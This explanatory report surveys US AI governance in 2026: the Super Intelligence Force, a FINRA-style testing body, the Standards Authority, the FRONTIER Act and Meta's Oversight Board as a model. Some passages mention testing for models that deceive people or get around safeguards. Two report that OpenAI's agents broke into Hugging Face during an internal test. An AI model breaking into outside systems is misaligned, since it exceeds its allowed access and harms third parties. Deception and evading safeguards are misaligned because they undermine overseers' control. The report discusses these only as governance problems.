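The US government created its own coordinating body, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026. It grew out of the accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

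The Force set up three committees at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) lists them as follows:

- Reporting and response, under Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology, who is designing a way for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- Critical infrastructure, under Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.
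- Law enforcement and responsibility, under Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

A separate working group will oversee the September accord. The White House's AI task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. According to Gold (2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), the report's subjects are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models.

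The Super Intelligence Force resembles the coordination committee in many ways. It brings together agencies responsible for different parts of the problem and leaves enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. Both also prefer to avoid regulation. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that no new laws or rules were discussed at the Force's first meeting. The Force may even let the AI companies create their own standards body.

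| | Coordination committee | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Respected figures, perhaps retired | Serving officials whom the president chose |
| Companies and the public | Help to steer it | It consults them |
| Source of influence | Reputation | The White House |
| Expected life | Long enough to build trust | 120 days |
| If a company refuses | Publicises it or recommends a law | Can involve agencies with legal powers |

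The Force can get a meeting with any AI company in the country, a problem that Marchant and Wallach never quite solved, but it lacks independence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, but the officials in charge all serve the president. Technical staff may come under the same influence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, an independent division that tests models, were reporting informally to a White House office. A company or a foreign government could reasonably ask whether the centre would report the same findings if they embarrassed the administration.

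The Force's latest known recommendation concerns the same gap as the agents example. In October its leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would not be tolerated. In mid-November it tried an incentive instead, advising federal agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents over the next 12 months, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's news page.

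This could help, since fear of penalties is an obvious reason to keep an incident quiet. But it is advice to federal agencies, so it cannot determine a company's obligations under Californian or European law. It also benefits the companies without guaranteeing anything to the people whose computers their agents break into. If those people had been on the steering committee, they would probably have asked for a deadline in return.

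The Force's 120 days end around 12 February 2027, unless the president extends them. The New York and Illinois reporting laws take effect a few weeks earlier, giving companies two more sets of rules to reconcile.

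## Should an industry-funded body test AI models before release?

The Super Intelligence Force may let AI companies create a standards body, an arrangement that has a precedent in finance. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body, funded mostly by the industry, that would test leading AI models before release. He modelled it on FINRA, which polices stockbrokers. FINRA can put a firm out of business, but only because federal law makes brokers join it and a public regulator supervises it. By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body with neither compulsory membership nor supervision by a public regulator.

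### How FINRA works

Congress let brokers start policing themselves in 1938, partly because a public regulator would have needed far more staff to watch thousands of small firms. FINRA, the industry body that now does this policing, took its present form in 2007 and has more than 3,000 member firms. One of those firms might, for example, be selling risky investments to pensioners who don't understand them.

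1. *The firm has to belong.* Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, and members' fees pay for most of its work.
2. *A rule forbids the sales.* FINRA writes the rule, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve it.
3. *Examiners inspect the firm.* They read its records and can demand documents and testimony.
4. *A panel decides the penalty.* It can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

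A firm expelled from FINRA generally can no longer sell to the public. FINRA's board has more public governors than industry governors, to keep the industry from controlling its own regulator, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

The table shows how this would carry over to Hassabis's proposal, which has a voluntary stage and a compulsory one.

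| | FINRA | AI body, voluntary stage | AI body, compulsory stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all brokers that serve the public | Leading AI companies that choose to | Every company that offers a frontier model in the US |
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly AI companies | Mostly AI companies |
| What examiners check | Mainly how a firm has behaved | A new model | A new model |
| What happens after a failure | A fine, suspension or expulsion | The company decides | The company can't release the model in the US |

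Expulsion would be a much weaker penalty in the voluntary stage. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business, while an AI company that left a voluntary body would lose some reputation and no longer have to follow the rules.

### Thirty days before release

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body set the minimum scores on a group of benchmarks that make a model a frontier model. Any developer whose model reached those scores would be a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it published its models for download. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

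A Frontier Lab would give the body each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test how much the model could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also look for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards when it works as an agent. The companies would help write the first tests, which the body would update perhaps every three months. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train models to pass them.

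Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough.

Thirty days is long enough for some of this work. If grading an answer takes a minute, ten people could grade the 30,000 answers in the earlier example in about 50 hours each. But nobody can predict how long it will take to find a trick that no one has thought of yet. "Up to" 30 days is also a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before the launch would still be cooperating.

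The benchmark scores could also create a bad incentive. Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry prestige, which would encourage companies to score as high as they can. But once the title also made testing compulsory, a company near the threshold would have a reason to score just below it.

A more serious gap is that the review starts when a company is ready to release a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Such a review would also do little about models that people can download from abroad, beyond stopping American cloud companies from hosting them.

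Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, who all head leading AI companies, favoured outside testing and a body that could limit access to the most dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). About a month earlier, Amodei had suggested a different model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), SiliconANGLE reported. The FAA is a government agency that certifies each airliner design before the plane can carry passengers, which is closer to what Hassabis wants than FINRA's inspections of brokers are.

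### From a federal plan to a private one

The US government had already outlined a voluntary review when Hassabis published his proposal. President Trump's executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, issued on 1 June according to the dates in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), described a light system of review that the government would create with AI companies.

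The government took much stronger measures that same month, barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a result. OpenAI also made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal reported that both companies thought the government had overreacted. This helps explain why they wanted a regulator, since a company can plan for a known test much more easily than for an improvised ban.

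In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent backed a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Banks, which were worried about AI-assisted hacking, would have helped AI companies set the standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but it was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what it would test and how the SEC would supervise it.

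The SEC is an odd supervisor for a body that tests AI models for biological weapons risks. Fortune (2026) explained the choice by describing the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations. That seems too strong, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a self-regulatory body for futures traders, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises an industry-funded one that writes and enforces reliability rules for the electricity grid. Congress would have to pass a law to give an AI body a supervisor with more relevant knowledge.

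The voluntary review became more formal in August, when officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House and agreed on a framework. The government kept the text private, and smaller AI companies were unhappy about it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

Plans for a public-private regulator then stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order, which may or may not have grown out of Bessent's plan. 李's Chinese news report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

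OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It does not seem to have opened by early December.

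The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the companies had not said what enforcement powers it would have. They were still debating whether it should run tests itself, because the Commerce Department's AI standards centre already does so. Some members of the working group doubted that the centre had the resources to keep up. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face evaluation at first. Some people in the industry feared that the Authority would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source ones.

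The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The outside auditor checks whether the controls work, but a company with excellent controls could still release a model that is too dangerous.

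The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. In October, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected the Force's leader, Jay Clayton, to treat this as implicit approval for a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton knows such organisations well because he oversaw one, FINRA, as chair of the SEC.

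Nothing in the Accord is legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that under its terms the companies would press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The libertarian Cato Institute viewed the autumn's agreements more favorably. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways, but he thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained open.

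### When the company pays its examiner

In their July article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer. They raise five questions that its designers would have to settle, beginning with independence. They think the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators is the credit-rating industry before the 2008 financial crisis.

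A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Since the 1970s, the borrower has usually paid for the rating, although investors are the ones who rely on it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling bundles of mortgages could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the agency whose opinion they liked best. Moody's, one of the largest agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis.

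Shopping for ratings does damage even if every examiner is honest. Suppose three evaluators each have an 80% chance of noticing that an AI model is too dangerous, and that their mistakes are independent. A company that has to use one of them gets a wrong pass 20% of the time. If it can ask all three in private and publish the best result, the chance of a wrong pass is

1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

A single body that tested every model would remove this problem, because companies could not choose another tester. The comparison with credit ratings therefore applies less to Hassabis's body than to the Standards Authority, if the Authority certifies several auditors and lets companies choose between them. The Authority could address this by assigning the auditor itself. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, but the final law only required a study of it, and borrowers still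 choose their agencies.

A single body would still depend on very few companies, as an industry-funded coordination committee would. Public governors help, but the Council on Foreign Relations authors warn that these governors' conflicts of interest can change over time and draw the board away from the public's priorities.

Their main remedy is to give three functions separate organisations and funding from the start. *Specifications* set the standards for safety, such as a ceiling of one harmful answer in ten thousand, and for proper testing. AI companies would not fund these. *Infrastructure* is the shared equipment and software for testing, which the companies would fund, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering association that runs AI benchmarks. *Evaluation* is testing a particular model.

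This would stop companies from paying the people who decide how much danger is acceptable. Of these proposals, it best addresses the credit-rating problem, but it can't remove every conflict of interest. Most people who can test a frontier model work for AI companies or could earn much more by joining one, and an examiner who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient, whoever pays their salary.

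### Secrets, allies and staff

FINRA's inspectors have never discovered a national security secret, but an AI body's inspectors soon would. If they found that a model could break into power stations, an attacker could use that finding too. The body would also hold unreleased models from every leading company, so foreign spies would try hard to get in. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that if intelligence agencies control the body too tightly, it becomes a branch of them without their legal protections, but if they stay away from it, nobody may examine the most dangerous abilities before an adversary does.

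Foreign governments may not trust the results either. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo have little reason to let an American body funded by American companies decide which models are safe for their citizens. In the United States, people who worry about jobs or privacy would get little from a body that tests only for hacking, pathogens and deception. In a later article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen suggests a second class of members, including hospitals and banks that use AI, government laboratories and public interest groups. These members could publish their objections or take them to a government overseer if the companies rejected their advice. That would give them more influence than a seat at the meetings, provided the overseer had some power over the companies.

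Testers also need access to the models. Companies currently grant it one release at a time, at their own discretion and under a non-disclosure agreement, so an evaluator that displeases a company may not get to test its next model. Only a legal right of access would fully solve this. Staffing would still be a problem. If six companies each released a new model every month and every review took 30 days, the body would need enough staff to run about six reviews at once.

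The last of the five questions is measurement. Besides the problem of saturated tests, evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are. A certificate also describes a model only as it was on the day of the test, and the developer may update the model the following week. Hassabis's quarterly updates would help keep the tests current, but they would not show whether an earlier certificate still applied to an updated model.

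### A lesson from Nasdaq

Steele, a critic of self-regulation in finance, worries that the rules for AI will favour a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, supports his concern. The association owned the Nasdaq stock market and was also supposed to police the dealers who traded there.

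In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, although they were allowed to. This kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares therefore paid at least $125 more than necessary. The SEC investigated, and in 1996 it censured the dealers' association for failing to police the market and made it spend $100 million on better supervision. The association also moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary.

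The industry's self-regulator had missed or tolerated a practice that cost the public a great deal. Outsiders found it in published data, and the SEC, a public regulator, had the power to force a change. An AI body might keep its test results confidential, so outside researchers would find it harder to notice problems, and the planned Standards Authority would have no regulator like the SEC above it.

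Public regulators make mistakes too. The SEC received repeated warnings about the financier Bernard Madoff but failed to uncover his fraud, and the brokers' own regulators also missed it. The case for a public supervisor is that it gives outsiders a second place to complain, one the industry doesn't pay for. That argument supports the narrow role Steele would give self-regulation.

### Can a private body legally stop a release?

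According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier accepts that there are serious arguments for delegating regulatory power to private experts. But he warns that advocates of delegation may be overlooking constitutional barriers and self-regulation's history of failures.

One barrier is that Congress can't simply give some companies power over their competitors. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the larger coal producers could set working hours for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a new coal law because industry boards could only propose prices and a government commission set them. FINRA depends on the same distinction, and courts still enforce it. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC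 could review the decision.

An industry-funded body could publish its opinion of a model without government review. If it wanted to forbid a release, a government agency would probably need the power to review the decision first. The agency would need people who understood the tests and could work quickly, because a few months is a long time for an AI company to wait. So the more power the private body has, the less it reduces the government's need for its own experts.

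Approving rules raises the same conflict between speed and control. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide whether to approve a contested FINRA rule, although many minor rules take effect immediately. If an agency had to approve each change to the AI tests in this way, a quarterly update could be more than two quarters old when it took effect. The agency could instead approve the method for updating the tests, but it would then have less control over the tests' content.

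Antitrust law is a further obstacle to the slowdown Hassabis mentions, because competitors who agree to delay their products are usually breaking the law. Courts have shielded some arrangements in the securities industry from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises them closely. A private Standards Authority would have no such protection, so its members would need the kind of exemption Amodei has asked for.

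### Who has the staff?

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, and five individuals wrote to the Senate. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), calls for compulsory independent audits and for the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards. Evaluators would examine models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which would cover cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. States could add stricter rules.

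The usual reply is that the government can't do this work. Frazier argues that it has much less AI expertise than the companies, that its procedures are too slow or too arbitrary, and that its institutions are poorly suited to making the large investments in new science that testing requires. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) adds a political reason, preferring independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator under White House control. A company might agree with him because of the events of June 2026.

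Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, and it tests frontier models before release. A government can evidently do this work if it pays for capable testers and the companies cooperate.

Putting a government in charge also does not guarantee independent testing, because public agencies that lack staff tend to hand the work back to the industry. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. After two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, a congressional inquiry found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency.

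The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In its letter, the coalition insists that the government set the standards but asks only that the auditors be independent, so private organisations could do the audits. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also want to keep company money out of standard-setting. Running the tests takes a great deal of the technical expertise that the government lacks, but deciding how much danger to accept takes little. A government standard with independent private testers would therefore address much of the complaint about staff, as long as the companies didn't choose the testers.

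### Two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this arrangement. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and lets officials change the figure. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements. Large developers would have to report safety incidents and publish a plan that sets their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and explains how they decide whether to release a model.

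The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed private verifier to check how well they managed these risks. This would only partly solve the credit-rating problem, because the developer would still choose and presumably pay its verifier. The SEC had officially recognised the big rating agencies since 1975, but they still competed for the banks' business.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is far stricter. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). As the title suggests, critics think models people use every day already have these traits.

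| Plan | Who sets the standard | Who can block a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Federal officials, working with AI companies | Nobody, although the government has used export controls | Voluntary framework agreed in August |
| Treasury-backed regulator | AI companies and banks, under the SEC | Undecided | Under White House review in July; a draft order for a public-private body later stalled |
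| Hassabis's body | The body, at first with the companies' help | Nobody at first, later the body | Proposal |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | The companies | The company itself | Signed on 29 September |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The companies, through the Authority | No power announced | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department sets minimum rules, and developers set their own risk thresholds | Mainly the developer, under its published plan | Introduced on 23 July |
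| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in the law itself | The law bans whole classes of system | Introduced in September |

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a stricter power to block releases than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act contains. In the second stage of his plan, a frontier model must pass a test before anyone can deploy it in the United States. According to Restrepo, the Act regulates how a company reaches its decision and licenses the people who check it.

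Neither bill seems to have become law by early December. Both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI systems, as a priority for the next Congress.

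## Can an oversight board like Facebook's hold an AI company to account?

A company can also set up its own oversight board without waiting for Congress or its competitors to act. The best-known example is the Oversight Board of Meta, Facebook's owner, which began taking cases about disputed posts in October 2020 and issued its first rulings in January 2021. The Board can order Meta to restore or delete a post, but it can't make Meta change its rules and has no authority over which AI models Meta releases. An AI company that copied this design exactly would have a good way to correct individual mistakes, but its board couldn't stop the company's riskiest decisions.

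### How the Oversight Board works

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) provides for 11 to 40 members, who serve up to three terms of three years. Meta picked the first co-chairs, and Meta and the co-chairs then chose the other original members together. The Board now finds new members, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for an unwelcome decision.

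The trust also pays for the board's members and their staff, using money that Meta contributes and can't take back. But Meta chooses the trustees, and under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) it decides how much more to give after reading the trust's reports.

Suppose Meta deletes somebody's post about a war.

1. *The user appeals.* She has to exhaust Meta's own appeals first, and then has 15 days to go to the Board. People who reported a post that Meta left up can appeal too, and Meta can refer difficult cases itself.
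2. *The Board chooses its cases.* A committee normally decides within 90 days whether to take a case, and prefers those that could guide many later decisions.
3. *A panel studies the case.* It has five members, at least one of them from the region that the post mainly affects. They read the user's statement and Meta's explanation, and can consult experts. They can also ask Meta for more information, but Meta may refuse if it thinks the panel doesn't reasonably need it.
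4. *The panel decides.* It asks whether Meta followed its own rules and values, and pays particular attention to human rights. The whole Board sees the draft and can send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to publish within 90 days of announcing the case.
5. *Meta obeys.* It has seven days to restore or remove the post, unless that would break the law. It also looks for identical posts in a similar context and acts on them if it judges this feasible.

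A case that took the full time at every stage would end 202 days (15 + 90 + 90 + 7) after Meta's final decision. In an emergency, the Board can rule within 30 days.

The panel can also recommend changes, such as rewriting a vague rule. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but can reject the recommendations. In a Lawfare discussion, Kenji Yoshino, a Board member who teaches constitutional law, compared the arrangement to judicial review, with Meta's rules in place of statutes. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but Meta funds the Board, and courts don't usually depend on one of the parties for their budget.

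The Board covers posts, photos, videos and comments on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its list of *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* also includes a 2026 case about a banned account. WhatsApp and private messages are outside its scope. The Board can therefore review an AI-generated video that a user posts, but not what Meta's chatbot tells someone in private.

### A fake video of Haifa

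In June 2025, two days into the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a user in the Philippines posted a video of wrecked buildings in Haifa on a Facebook page that called itself a news source. The video closely resembled one on TikTok that the news agency AFP had identified as an AI fake. According to the Oversight Board, it drew more than 700,000 views, and six users reported it. Meta left it up, and one of the six appealed.

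Meta told the Board that the video did not break its rules on misinformation, because it had not directly contributed to a risk of imminent physical harm or to interference in politics. The Board took the case on 18 November, as Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) confirms. Meta then disabled three accounts linked to the page, citing signs of abuse and inauthenticity, which also removed the video. Even so, the Oversight Board (2025) continued with the case because it raised wider questions.

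The Board ruled against Meta on 10 March 2026 in its decision *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*. It criticised the company for leaving the video up without a label and called on it to give users more information about where images and videos come from. Meta was to label the video within seven days, according to Briefly's *Meta urged to boost oversight of fake AI videos*, a summary of a BBC report. When the Board ruled, the war had been over for more than eight months, and the Board had missed its own 90-day target by about three weeks.

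The Board seems to have had more effect on this video by choosing the case than by deciding it, since Meta looked properly at the page only after the Board took an interest. The Board's wider proposals could matter more, but Meta did not have to accept them. The Board was still pressing Meta to act in a later article, *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

An earlier case had a better result. In February 2024 the Board agreed with Meta that an altered video of President Biden could stay on Facebook, but it called the company's rule on manipulated media incoherent. Two months later Meta changed the rule, announcing that it would label much more AI-generated content.

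### One decision for every 100,000 appeals

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Appeals to the Board in 2022 | Nearly 1.3 million |
| Case decisions in 2022 | 12, of which nine overturned Meta |
| Decisions by July 2026 | More than 200 |
| Recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025 | 326 |
| Recommendations that Meta had carried out, was working on or said it already followed | 74% of 317 |

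In 2022 the Oversight Board decided about one case for every 100,000 appeals, so its influence depends on Meta applying the Board's few decisions to millions of similar posts.

The share of decisions the Board overturns doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong, because the Board picks cases that raise doubts. It also issues short "summary decisions" in cases where Meta has already admitted a mistake, and these count as overturned.

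The 74% in the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) is also less impressive than it looks, because it includes unfinished work and recommendations that Meta said it was already following. Meta also tracks similar recommendations from three different cases as a single piece of work, so the 326 recommendations in Turner (2026), *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, are not all separate ideas.

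Still, Meta has published answers to hundreds of criticisms it could otherwise have ignored. No other large social network has submitted to anything similar.

### Meta changes the rules

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its American fact-checking programme and rely on notes written by users. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* describes how Meta also relaxed hate-speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ people, and would act on many kinds of violation only after a user complained. Meta did not consult the Board, and the charter did not require it to.

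Michael McConnell, a Board member speaking for himself, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like "buckling to political pressure". Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and other advocates went further and asked the members to resign together, arguing that Meta had given up any pretence of oversight.

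The board's members stayed, and in April they published their first decisions since the change. They complained, according to TheWrap, that Meta had "announced hastily" a new policy without showing that it had considered the effects on human rights, but Meta kept the policy.

Resigning would have embarrassed Meta for a few weeks and left users with nowhere to appeal, so staying was probably the better choice. But the episode showed that a board that judges a company mainly by the company's own rules has less to enforce once the company relaxes them. The same could happen at an AI company that sets its own danger thresholds, as most do.

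### Whether anything binds Meta

Kate Klonick, a law professor, watched Facebook's staff design the Board and published a detailed account in 2020. She thought the Board had great potential to give users a right to fair procedure and some part in governing the platform. Evelyn Douek, another legal scholar, argued in 2019 that a public explanation could help people accept a rule even when they disagreed with it.

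Douek's later article, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, is much more sceptical. The Board's decisions look like court rulings, she writes, but they technically bind no one, and Meta follows them because it promised to. The Board draws on human rights law made by states, but no state has given it a mandate, and it exists "at the whim of its creator".

Others objected to the choice of cases. One of the first concerned a Brazilian breast-cancer campaign whose photographs Instagram had removed for nudity. A critic in the Columbia Journalism Review thought this was hardly a difficult question for a panel of global experts, and that the mass removal of posts to comply with repressive laws was a much harder one. But the bylaws largely keep such cases away from the Board. It can't review a post that Meta has blocked after a valid report that the post was illegal, or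 a case where allowing the post could lead to government action against Meta.

In 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but found that the company should not have made the suspension indefinite. Facebook replaced it with a two-year ban and published rules for similar cases. The case is good evidence for Douek's earlier hope, because the company had to explain a decision it would probably have preferred to leave vague.

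The critics are right about the Board's legal position, but Meta's promise to follow the Board's rulings can be effective as long as breaking it would be embarrassing. Meta has had little reason to break it, because restoring a post costs the company almost nothing. Its record is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if a ruling cost it a billion dollars.

### Funding to 2028 and a search for new clients

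Meta gave the trust $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million, according to the Oversight Board. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 it added $13 million, less than half the earlier yearly minimum, to keep the Board running through 2028, as Rooprai and Singh reported for Reuters.

In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, presented the funding as a renewed commitment. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* is bleaker. Its sources said Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Staff expected layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases to the Board. An irrevocable trust protects money the company has already paid, but a board whose money will run out in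 two years still has a reason to please its funder.

One possibility was for the trust to set up a new body to work for other technology companies. The Board has been moving in that direction. In May 2026 it was collecting comments for a study of chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds. In July it published research suggesting that leading AI models might be restricting free expression. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) described the research as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. In October the Board addressed AI developers directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

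However, the Board had no power over any AI developer. It could not start taking their cases without legal changes, and Meta had not acted on those changes by May, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026).

### From posts to models

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that much of the Board's structure would suit AI companies. Both are members of the Board, so they have an interest in the answer. They would give an AI board irrevocable funding and members from around the world who could be dismissed only for cause. The board would publish its reasons, and the company would have to respond to its advice as well as its binding decisions. They also want a standard that the company can't change whenever it becomes inconvenient, such as human rights law or a constitution the company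 has committed to in advance.

An oversight board would work well for disputes like Meta's. Suppose a biologist loses her account because an AI company mistakes her research for an attempt to build a weapon. A panel could examine her case, restore her access and tell the company how to avoid the same mistake. Even if the ruling came six months late, the company could still undo most of the harm to her.

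A model release is different because one decision affects everybody at once. If the model is available only through the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it, though attackers may already have used it. If the company has published the model for download, no later ruling can recall it. A slow case at Meta's Board can take more than six months, so even a withdrawal could come too late to matter. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released its successor in November.

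Meta's Board has to ignore almost all its appeals, but an AI company releases only a few major models a year, so a board could examine every one before release. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five questions for designing such a board. The right-hand column below gives one possible set of answers for a board meant to stop dangerous models.

| Question | Meta's Oversight Board | A board that could stop a release |
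|---|---|---|
| What is it responsible for? | Individual posts, after Meta has acted | Every frontier model, before release and before wide use inside the company |
| What is its legal structure? | A trust and a company outside Meta | An outside trust, or a committee of directors with a written power to refuse |
| Who sits on it? | Mainly experts on speech, law and human rights | Also people who can judge security and alignment tests |
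| How does it decide, and are its decisions binding? | By majority; binding only on individual posts | No release without its approval, so a deadlock means waiting |
| What resources does it need? | Meta's money, and information that Meta agrees to provide | Several years of funding, its own technical staff and direct access to models |

Schuett and colleagues describe other tasks, such as advising the directors, reviewing how the company manages risk and hearing from whistleblowers. These require less power than a veto, so a company might agree to them more readily. But a board that only advises will have the least influence when following its advice would cost the company a lot of money.

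A delay could be very expensive. If a new model would bring in $100 million a week (an invented figure), a 90-day delay would cost the company about $1.3 billion. It might also lose customers to a rival with a less strict board or none. Few companies would keep such a costly promise for long unless the law or their own legal structure required it.

### Could the board stop a release?

Four technology companies have tried some version of an ethics or safety body. The table shows whether each body could stop a release and whether it ever has.

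| Body | Can it stop a release? | Has it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | No, it could only advise | No; Google closed it before it met |
| Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | No, it could only advise | Axon followed its advice on face recognition in 2019 and paused a drone project in 2022 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | No publicly confirmed case |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only indirectly, through the directors it appoints | No publicly known case |

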